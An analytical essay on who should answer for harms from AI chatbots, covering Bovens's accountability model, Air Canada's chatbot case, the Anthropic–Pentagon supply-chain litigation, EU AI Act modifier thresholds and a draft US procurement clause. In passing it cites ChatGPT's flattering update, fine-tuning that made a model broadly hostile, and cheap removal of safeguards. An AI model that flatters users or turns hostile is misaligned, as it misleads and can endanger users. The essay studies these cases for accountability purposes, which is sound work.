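OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin had first given a different explanation, that the company "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A leaked copy of that prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. OpenAI later described the prompt only as part of the remedy. Both explanations could be partly right, because a model trained to please might take such an instruction too far. Separating the two causes would require running the old and new models with each version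 of the prompt, and OpenAI reports no such test in either of its accounts.

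## Why the ability to change a model matters for accountability

After ChatGPT became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Publishing an explanation is only one part of accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

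Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition fits companies too. A forum can be a court, a regulator, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences can be damages, a fine or a ruined reputation. The forum may approve of what the actor did, but consequences must be possible. By this test, a company that publishes its system prompts becomes more transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine them.

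The actor held accountable has to be a person or an organisation, because an algorithm can't face consequences in the way that they can (Nabben, 2024, *AI as a constituted system*). So when a chatbot gives harmful advice, somebody has to work out which organisation should answer for it. One way is to ask who could have changed the chatbot's behaviour.

### From control to accountability

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant tells a customer that a tall bookcase doesn't need wall fixings, and the bookcase falls on them. The argument from control to accountability goes like this:

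1. An organisation that can change the assistant's behaviour could have prevented the bad advice. The shop could have added a line to the system prompt or tested another model. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful about safety.
2. The same organisation can stop the assistant from repeating the advice. The shop can do this today for its own customers, and the developer can do it more slowly for everyone who uses the model.
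3. It can explain what happened, because it knows or can find out what it changed, when and why. The customer has only the reply.
4. A forum wants an explanation, a remedy and some reason to expect better in future. An organisation with no influence over the assistant can offer very little of this.
5. Whoever can change the assistant should therefore answer for it, each organisation for the part that it can change.

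The conclusion also needs the moral premise that people ought to avoid harming others when they can do so with reasonable effort and expense. Few would reject this, but what it requires depends on how much effort and expense is reasonable. The shop could have added a line about wall fixings in minutes, but it could not reasonably have spent tens of thousands of dollars training its own model.

The abilities to prevent, repair and explain can also belong to different organisations. An organisation that hosts the model can stop the harm within minutes by switching the model off, but it may not know why the model gave the advice.

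### Ability, use and knowledge

An organisation may be able to change a model without having done so, or may change it without knowing what effect the change will have. People often don't distinguish between these cases when they say that a company "controls" its AI.

| Situation | Could it change the behaviour? | Did it? | Did it know the likely effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop leaves wall fixings out of its prompt | Yes | No | Yes, if its own leaflets warn about falling bookcases |
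| A company fine-tunes a model on insecure code in 2023, and the model becomes hostile in general | Yes | Yes | No, as researchers first described this effect in 2025 |
| Another company does the same in 2026 | Yes | Yes | It should have |
| A customer notices that the assistant gives bad advice | No | No | Yes |

An organisation's ability to change a model, its use of that ability and its knowledge of the risks matter at different stages of Bovens's definition of accountability. The ability alone is enough reason to make the organisation explain itself. Whether it used that ability helps a forum decide what caused the harm, and what it knew or should have known affects how much blame it deserves. A company that trained a model on insecure code in 2023 should still have to explain and repair the result, but it deserves less blame than one that did so in 2026.

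In the case of ChatGPT's flattery, OpenAI could change the model and had done so, but it knew only part of the effect because it had not tested for flattery. A company can't excuse itself for not running a test if the test would have been easy to run and the fault was foreseeable.

### When control is divided

The most common objection is that no single organisation controls a modern AI product. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. People outside a large organisation struggle to work out who contributed what to a decision, and sometimes everyone involved can blame somebody else.

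Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe how this happens in AI supply chains. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. The passing remark ends up as a formal priority report. Each organisation typically sees and controls only its own part of the chain.

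Such a chain can do harm even if each part works as advertised. Suppose employees send 10,000 messages a month, 20 of which concern a real crisis. If the classifier catches 95% of the real crises and wrongly flags 2% of the other messages, it will flag 19 real crises and about 200 false ones. If the employer's software files a report for every flag, more than 90% of the reports will be wrong, even though the classifier's maker can truthfully say that it classifies about 98% of messages correctly.

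Organisations that divide control in this way each still have some of it. The employer could have had a person read each flagged message before filing a report, and the classifier's maker could have warned that most flags would be false when real crises are rare. Each can be held accountable for not taking that step.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with many hands inside one organisation, and they can be adapted to a supply chain:

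- The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor and ignore who did what inside it. This works for each company in the chain, but doesn't help to choose between them.
- It can start at the top and let each level question the one below. A supply chain has no top, but the deployer can play this part by answering to its customers and then demanding answers from its suppliers.
- It can hold any member responsible for the whole. This is quick but often unfair, since a host that only ran the computers could end up paying for the developer's mistake.
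- It can judge each member by its own contribution. Bovens considers this the most adequate morally, but the forum then needs evidence of what each one contributed.

For a customer, starting with the deployer makes the most sense, because the customer knows who the deployer is and the deployer chose the suppliers. Judging each company by its contribution is a fairer way to divide the cost among them afterwards.

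A deployer can also decide in advance who is responsible for what. Nabben studied BlockScience, an engineering firm that connected GPT-4 to its internal documents. The technical team met weekly to monitor the system and could restrict its data, change its settings or switch it off. A separate council dealt with misuse by staff. This division gave the firm clear lines of responsibility, but the system was an internal trial, and Nabben also did contract work for the firm. It did not cover GPT-4's training, which only OpenAI could change.

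### When nobody could predict the effect

A second objection is that organisations can't fairly be held accountable for effects they couldn't foresee. Fine-tuning on lists of numbers can give a model a preference for owls, which no one would guess from reading the numbers. Neumann and Singh add that components can behave differently in combination than they do alone. In a comparison they borrow, you can take a tomato out of a salad, but once the ingredients are blended into a soup, nobody can easily tell which one tastes wrong. AI agents make prediction even harder because they may choose their tools as they work, so the chain of components differs from one task to the next.

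The difficulty of predicting what a change will do is a good reason to blame organisations less for surprising effects, but a weaker reason to excuse them from answering for those effects at all. A company that can't predict a specific fault can still expect some faults, so it can release a change gradually, watch for problems and keep the previous version ready.

Suppose a product handles a million conversations a day and a new model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A full release would cause about 100 dangerous conversations a day. If the company first sends only 1% of conversations to the new model, there will be about one a day, with a 95% chance of at least one within three days. If somebody notices it, the company can withdraw the model after about three harmful conversations instead of 300, even if it didn't predict the fault.

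Unpredictability is also a reason not to use a model for some purposes. If a hospital can't predict how its chatbot will respond to questions about doses, it can choose not to let the chatbot answer them, and the hospital should be accountable for what it chooses.

### When avoiding control pays

If organisations are accountable only for what they can change, they have a reason to limit what they can change. A shop could run a model without a system prompt, never test it and keep no records, then say that everything depended on the developer. A developer could publish its model's weights and say that it no longer controls them.

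These organisations have already exercised control. The shop chose a model and offered it to customers, and can still withdraw it. The developer decided what to train on and whether to publish the weights, knowing that it couldn't recall them afterwards. Accountability should also depend on the control that an organisation could reasonably have had. A shop that declines to write a one-line instruction, when doing so would cost nothing, is in much the same position as one that writes a bad instruction.

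This doesn't entirely remove the incentive to avoid control. What counts as reasonable control is open to argument, and an organisation that avoided control will argue that it was too expensive. Organisations would gain less by avoiding control if everyone who offers an AI product to the public had a minimum duty, whatever their level of control.

### When somebody else has the evidence

An organisation that has to explain a decision made with AI often can't. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis Piernot wrote with Ana Jankov for the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, gives the examples of a hiring filter that rejects a candidate, a credit score that leads a lender to refuse a loan, and software that closes a customer's complaint. European law is becoming clearer about who has the legal duty in such cases, but the evidence may be spread among the company using the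 system, its software supplier, the cloud provider and the model's developer.

According to Piernot and Jankov, companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds or later processing. A system that a company tested in spring may behave differently by autumn, and without these records it may be impossible to tell which configuration produced a disputed result.

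A deployer with a duty to explain should also have a duty to obtain the evidence it needs, and suppliers who hold that evidence should have to share it. Lacking the evidence should not excuse the deployer, because it could have asked for it before it started using the system, when it was still free to choose another supplier. A small shop has little power to demand logs from a large developer, so getting suppliers to share evidence probably requires standard contract terms or legislation.

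### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered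 it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

An Air Canada employee had admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot used "misleading words", and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. So the airline could evidently get the behaviour changed, but the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on this or on who had built the chatbot. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model. This lack of information didn't help the airline, because putting the chatbot on its website for customers to rely on was enough to make it responsible.

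The case also shows how a forum can deal with missing evidence. Air Canada disputed the amount of the claim without producing its real bereavement fare. The tribunal drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 per flight. If courts treated missing prompts and model versions the same way, companies would have a strong reason to keep them. However, this was a small claim in one Canadian province, and other courts don't have to follow the decision.

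### The US states and OpenAI

OpenAI, which US states sued in October 2026, both develops and deploys the models behind ChatGPT. It trains them, sets their hyperparameters, writes the system prompt and decides which model answers by default. It can't blame a supplier for the model or a business customer for the instructions, so the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed, mostly arises inside the company.

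That settles the question of ability but not the other two. To connect OpenAI's choices to a particular harm, a court would need to know what the company had changed before the relevant conversations and what its tests had found. Users also influence what ChatGPT writes, and OpenAI could argue that some of them worked hard to get round its safeguards. That defence would be stronger for a rare failure than for one that happens in ordinary use.

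### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the third dispute, the US government treated a developer's control over its model as a danger. The military had used versions of Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two.

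In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite results.

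On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). An official's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence before the court contradicted this. Once the model was on the department's systems, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it, or see what users typed. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was only a contractual promise, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

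The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In Bovens's terms, the department was the actor and the court was the forum. The department's only explanation was a four-page memo that did not describe how Anthropic could have interfered with a deployed model.

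On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that somebody may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt, deny or manipulate its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. This left the department unsure whether Claude would work as it needed.

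The decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took it to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". This required no bad motive, since the majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the statute as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department considered unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but its article quotes both opinions directly.

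The two courts applied different laws and considered different kinds of control. Lin considered what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery, which was nothing, while the majority in Washington considered what Anthropic had done beforehand. A trained tendency to refuse some requests stays in the model after delivery, and Anthropic also trains the next version. Anthropic therefore continues to influence Claude, but the department can test for that influence and reject a new version. The California record does not support the fear of secret interference during an operation.

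Every developer has this kind of influence. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions would fit any large language model. Anthropic stood out because it refused to accept a contract term. The majority considered this a legitimate reason for the exclusion, whereas Lin thought the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic.

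Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential tool keeps control over its lawful military uses. A commander does need to know in advance what a model will refuse to do. But the department could learn much of this by testing, and switching to another company's model would not remove the rest of the uncertainty.

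The decision could also encourage developers to avoid having control over their models. If a developer's ability to restrict its model counts as a security risk, a company that wants military contracts has a reason to build in fewer restrictions. The company would then be less able to prevent harm, and it could more easily excuse itself when harm occurs.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November.

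### Records that show who changed what

The political scientist Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, writes that holding anyone to account involves "establishing facts and assigning causality". For a language model, this requires records of training, hyperparameter tuning, fine-tuning, system prompts and model selection, as well as of each disputed reply.

| Subject | What to record | What an outsider could find out |
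|---|---|---|
| Training | Data sources, rewards, dated copies of the model, test results | Whether the developer caused a tendency or knew of it before release |
| Hyperparameters | The values used in each run | Why two runs on the same data gave different models |
| Fine-tuning | The examples, the original model, the finished model or adapter, who approved the job | Whether a fault appeared only after fine-tuning |
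| System prompt | Every version, with its author, approver and time of use | Who added an instruction and when |
| Model selection | The exact version, the host and any router's choice | Which model wrote the reply |
| Each reply | The complete text the model received, the decoding and effort settings, the raw reply and any later filtering | What the model and the software around it each contributed |

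A saved prompt file is not enough for accountability, as xAI found with Grok. Neither is a log of only the user's message and the final reply. If a filter deletes a safety warning from the reply, the log will make it look as though the model never gave one.

With these records and a copy of the model, an auditor can test whether a change made a harmful reply more likely. In the earlier notation, the auditor takes the recorded message x and reply y and calculates:

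p_θ(y | new s, x) ÷ p_θ(y | old s, x)

If the reply had a probability of 0.24 with the new system prompt and 0.03 with the old one, the new prompt made it eight times as likely. This comparison covers only one exact wording, so the auditor should also generate a few hundred replies with each prompt and count how many give the same bad advice.

Sometimes two organisations change something at about the same time. Suppose the developer updates its model in the week that the furniture shop rewrites its prompt. The auditor runs every combination and finds these rates of dangerous advice:

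| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 5% |
| New model | 10% | 40% |

The new prompt alone adds 3 percentage points and the new model alone adds 8, but together they add 38. The other 27 points come from the combination, so neither the shop nor the developer can truthfully blame only the other. The auditor can't calculate a fair division of those 27 points, because it depends on what the shop and the developer knew, for example whether the developer had announced the update and whether the shop had tested its new prompt on the updated model.

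A company could alter its logs after an accident. To make such changes detectable, it can regularly give an outside body a hash of each log file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later changes the file, its hash will no longer match the one the outside body holds. The outside body doesn't need to see the file itself.

Detailed records also create risks. Logged conversations may contain medical or financial details. Neumann and Singh warn that publishing safety instructions can help attackers get round them. They suggest controlled disclosure, so a company might show its full logs to a court or an auditor and only a summary to the public.

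The test also requires the original model, which the provider of a hosted model may retire before a case reaches court. A deployer that uses a hosted model can save its prompts and settings but not the model's parameters, so only the developer can keep a copy to run again.

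## How laws and contracts turn these abilities into duties

Records of who changed a model matter most when a rule attaches consequences to the change. Laws and contracts give duties to whoever performs particular acts, such as fine-tuning a model on a very large scale or putting it to a new use. The European Union and the US government have chosen different acts. For example, writing a system prompt creates no duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but it can create heavy ones under the EU's rules for high-risk systems. A draft American contract clause specifically mentions writing system prompts.

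### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the organisation that develops the model, or has somebody develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

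An organisation that modifies a model someone else trained, known as a downstream modifier, can also become a provider. According to the Commission, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

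Suppose a company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company uses 100 million tokens, the equivalent of several hundred novels. At six operations per parameter per token, the figures are:

- **Original training:** 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- **Threshold:** one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- **Fine-tuning:** 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

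The job would have to be 50,000 times larger to reach the threshold. Under the earlier assumptions about training costs, its computing would cost about $60 to $120, compared with about $3 million to $6 million for a job at the threshold.

The number of parameters appears in both calculations, so it cancels out. A company that fine-tunes every parameter crosses the threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did, which here means more than 5 trillion. Hardly any company has that much text of its own. The Commission accepts that few modifications may qualify now and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

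A different threshold applies if the company doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, this fallback is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, including the 70-billion-parameter one, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². That is about 63 times lower than the threshold based on the 70-billion-parameter model's actual training compute, so the company would cross it with 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. If a developer keeps its training figures secret, some of its customers can therefore become providers at the lower threshold. The number of parameters and a rough count of training tokens are enough for an estimate, so a company planning a large job should ask the developer for them.

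A modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for its own changes. It must document the modification and the new data, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for such models.

The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), any later training by the developer, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

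When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the provider counts as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case and says control of the weights may be an important factor. If the furniture shop fine-tunes Gemini through Google's service and Google keeps the weights, the shop may not count as the modifier.

Choosing a model can be enough to make a company its provider. Suppose a non-EU developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, but a software firm builds the model into a product for European customers anyway. The Commission would treat the firm as the model's provider, even though the firm hasn't changed any parameters.

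### Whether compute measures a change in behaviour

The Commission chose compute because it is a single number that reflects both model size and the amount of data, and because providers can estimate it fairly easily. A modification that uses a third of the original compute will probably involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. The Commission also thinks that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk.

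The threshold is relative so that companies using the same data get similar treatment. Training on 100 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model with 7 billion parameters and 4.2 × 10²² FLOP for one with 70 billion. A fixed threshold of 10²² FLOP would apply only to the company with the larger model.

But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly hostile used only 6,000 examples. At 300 tokens per example, the same fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly three million times less than the threshold. A company could also cross the threshold by training a model on 6 trillion tokens of text much like the original data, yet change its behaviour very little.

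This is less of a problem if the threshold only determines who has to document data and capabilities. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and its guidelines don't apply to liability law. A customer harmed by a small fine-tuning job can still bring a claim under other laws.

Systemic risk is harder to reconcile with the compute threshold. A few hundred training steps can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which may make a powerful model much more dangerous. Such a change could meet the Commission's main test, which is about significant differences in risk, while using almost no compute.

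The European Commission's publications leave some doubt about whether a small but dangerous modification would make the modifier a provider. The guidelines call the threshold "indicative" and require a case-by-case assessment, which leaves room to treat such a modification as significant. The Commission's *General FAQ* is more rigid, and says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

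### Changing the purpose of a system

Article 25 of the AI Act concerns whole systems, not models, and compute plays no part in it. The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and have the system assessed before release. Under Article 25, another company takes over these duties if it does any of the following:

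- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Fine-tuning, a new system prompt or a replacement model could each qualify, because the definition doesn't depend on the method.

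Suppose a recruitment agency takes a general-purpose chatbot and writes this system prompt: "Score each CV from 1 to 10 and reject everyone below 6." The agency has probably turned a general-purpose system into a high-risk one and so become its provider, even though it has done no training and is far below the one-third threshold. The furniture shop could fine-tune its assistant on 100 million tokens about bookcases and have far fewer duties under the same Act.

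Keeping the tool in-house wouldn't exempt the agency, because the Act's definitions, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, count supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service.

When someone else takes over as provider, the original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a ban in the chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the recruitment agency with all the duties without any right to the developer's help.

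Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, most rules on high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A company that modifies a high-risk system needs to check which date applies to that system.

### Compensation for defective software

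The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer, without proving negligence, when a defective product causes injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of personal data. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

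A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. That defence suited kettles better than software, which can change every week. The Directive therefore withdraws it where the defect comes from something within the "manufacturer's control", such as an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. A product is within the manufacturer's control in either of two situations:

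- The manufacturer integrates a component, updates the software or modifies the product, or it authorises or consents to somebody else doing so.
- The manufacturer has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through somebody else.

In the second situation, the ability to send updates counts even if the manufacturer has never used it. Suppose a company sells a heating controller that uses a language model to understand spoken requests. Two years later, it learns that the model sometimes turns the boiler off in freezing weather, and it does nothing. If a customer's pipes burst, the company can't avoid liability by pointing out that it hasn't changed the product since the sale, because it could have sent an update.

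The Directive also makes anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, liable as a manufacturer. If product-safety rules already define a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. An installer who replaces the controller's model without permission could therefore have to pay for the burst pipes, unless they prove that the defect was in a part the change didn't affect.

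Unlike the one-third threshold, this test depends on the danger a modification creates. A fine-tuning job that costs $60 can be substantial.

It's less clear how the Directive applies to bad advice, because it doesn't treat information by itself as a product. If the furniture shop's assistant tells a customer that a tall bookcase needs no wall fixings, and the customer is injured as a result, a court would have to decide whether the advice is a defect in the software or just wrong information. The Directive provides compensation only for a defect in a product.

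The Directive makes it easier to obtain records of who changed what. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective, much as the Canadian tribunal drew an adverse inference against Air Canada.

### What US agencies ask of their suppliers

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that requires language models bought by US federal agencies to be truthful and politically neutral. In memo M-26-04, issued that December, the director of the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to include these requirements in contracts (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*).

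Agencies often buy AI from a reseller or a company that has built somebody else's model into its software. Vought notes in the memo that suppliers closer to the developer can generally give more information, and tells agencies to consider this when applying the requirements. Every supplier must still provide an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; materials for users; and a way to report biased output. The developer will usually have written the first two, so a reseller can pass them on.

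An agency can ask for more if it needs to. It might ask a developer for information about training that affects factual accuracy, the system prompts that guide how the model handles disputed questions, and the results of bias tests. It can ask a supplier that didn't develop the model about any controls the supplier has added, such as system prompts, fine-tuning, classifiers and filters. A reseller that adds an instruction to avoid criticising a government programme could therefore have to disclose that instruction, though not the developer's training data.

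Disclosure also affects what the government allows. The executive order prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". Under this wording, a partisan instruction may be acceptable if users can read it, but would not be if it were in a hidden prompt.

Under the memo, agencies should avoid forcing suppliers to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights. But they should make the required disclosures a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

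### The General Services Administration's draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole federal government, has proposed more detailed terms in a draft of clause 552.239-7001. It published the draft in the Federal Register on 17 June 2026 and invited comments until 3 August (GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026)). GSA said it was gathering views before taking further action, so publication didn't bring the clause into force.

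An earlier draft had made the contractor answer for any "Service Provider" behind its AI system. It also gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", which resembles the wording that Anthropic refused to accept from the Pentagon. The June draft limits the licence to the purposes in the contract and divides the supply chain into four roles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) summarises them:

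- **Developer:** designs, trains or makes available the underlying model.
- **System operator:** hosts and runs the model.
- **System integrator:** selects, configures and adapts the model for a particular use, for example with system prompts, document sources and guardrails.
- **Service provider:** delivers the finished product to the government and its users.

These definitions depend on the tasks a company performs, whereas the Product Liability Directive also counts an unused ability to make changes. GSA is evidently concerned about that ability too. It asked the public whether the clause deals adequately with foreign-controlled models, where a change to the model could secretly affect the government's data or decisions without a change of contractor.

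The contractor has to pass the relevant duties down to the company in each role. These duties can reach organisations that have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*).

The clause applies when a language model processes government data. It exempts models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and uses that are incidental to the purchase. The draft defines the AI system to include system prompts, configurations and knowledge bases as well as the model.

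The section on bias is the most specific about how a company can shape a model. A contractor must not intentionally introduce partisan or ideological judgements through training data selection, fine-tuning, references to retrieved documents, system prompts or "other configuration methods". That last phrase might include hyperparameters, which aren't listed. Model selection isn't listed either, but the contractor must take due care in choosing and overseeing the developer and the others in the chain, and must tell the government which models it uses.

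The comments of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quote the periods for giving notice:

| Event | When the contractor must give notice |
|---|---|
| A planned replacement of a model, or another material change to it | At least 30 days before |
| A planned change to a model to comply with foreign law | At least 30 days before |
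| A change that makes the output materially more biased, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful | Within 7 days of identifying it |
| Any known failure to follow the clause | Within 72 hours |

The seven-day rule would suit an accidental change such as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, but the seven days begin only when the contractor identifies the change. A contractor that tests its product every week will therefore have more to report than one that never tests. The draft partly offsets this by also requiring regular evaluation of the system's outputs.

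If a contractor violates the rules on bias and doesn't correct the problem after a written warning, the government can end the contract and charge the contractor the reasonable cost of removing the system. The official who handles the contract caps that charge at a percentage of the contract's value. The earlier draft didn't cap the charge or require a warning first.

### What the contractors say

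Industry groups mainly object that the draft gives duties to companies that can't carry them out. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, argues that "contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control". Most contractors configure or use a model that another company trained. They can't see its training data, and they often learn about changes only from the developer's release notes. The Coalition wants a contractor to be liable only if somebody shows a link between the violation and what the contractor did or failed to do.

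The Business Software Alliance (2026) adds that contractors have no power to impose government terms on developers. It calls this "flow up", because the duties would have to pass from a customer to a much larger supplier. The draft lets a contractor rely on a signed statement from the developer instead, but the Coalition says large developers don't issue such statements for individual contracts. For open-weight models, there may be nobody to ask for a statement, and PSC (2026), another contractors' association, also describes the duties for developers of these models as unworkable.

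The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology companies, objects to the draft's wording. Every developer intentionally selects training data, so a careless reading could treat ordinary decisions as bias. The draft also defines a material change as one that "could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. Almost any software change could do that, and a large system may change hundreds or thousands of times a day. The association proposes counting only changes that are likely to have such an effect, given the system's importance and the degree of risk. The Business Software Alliance points out that a 30-day wait would also delay urgent security fixes.

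These objections are convincing on some points. A company that rents a model can't inspect how the developer chose its training data, and it can't give 30 days' notice of a change it hears about the same morning. A duty to report what it knows, or could find out with reasonable effort, would be fairer. The draft already uses a standard of reasonable effort for new versions of a model.

The Business Software Alliance goes too far when it writes that companies supplying systems built on language models "have no capacity to change LLM performance". They can't retrain a closed model, but they can change its answers with a system prompt, as xAI's changes to Grok's instructions showed. The Coalition likewise attributes neutrality mainly to the developer's training rather than the integrator's prompts. That may be true of a model's default answers, but it doesn't excuse an integrator whose own prompt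 introduced a slant.

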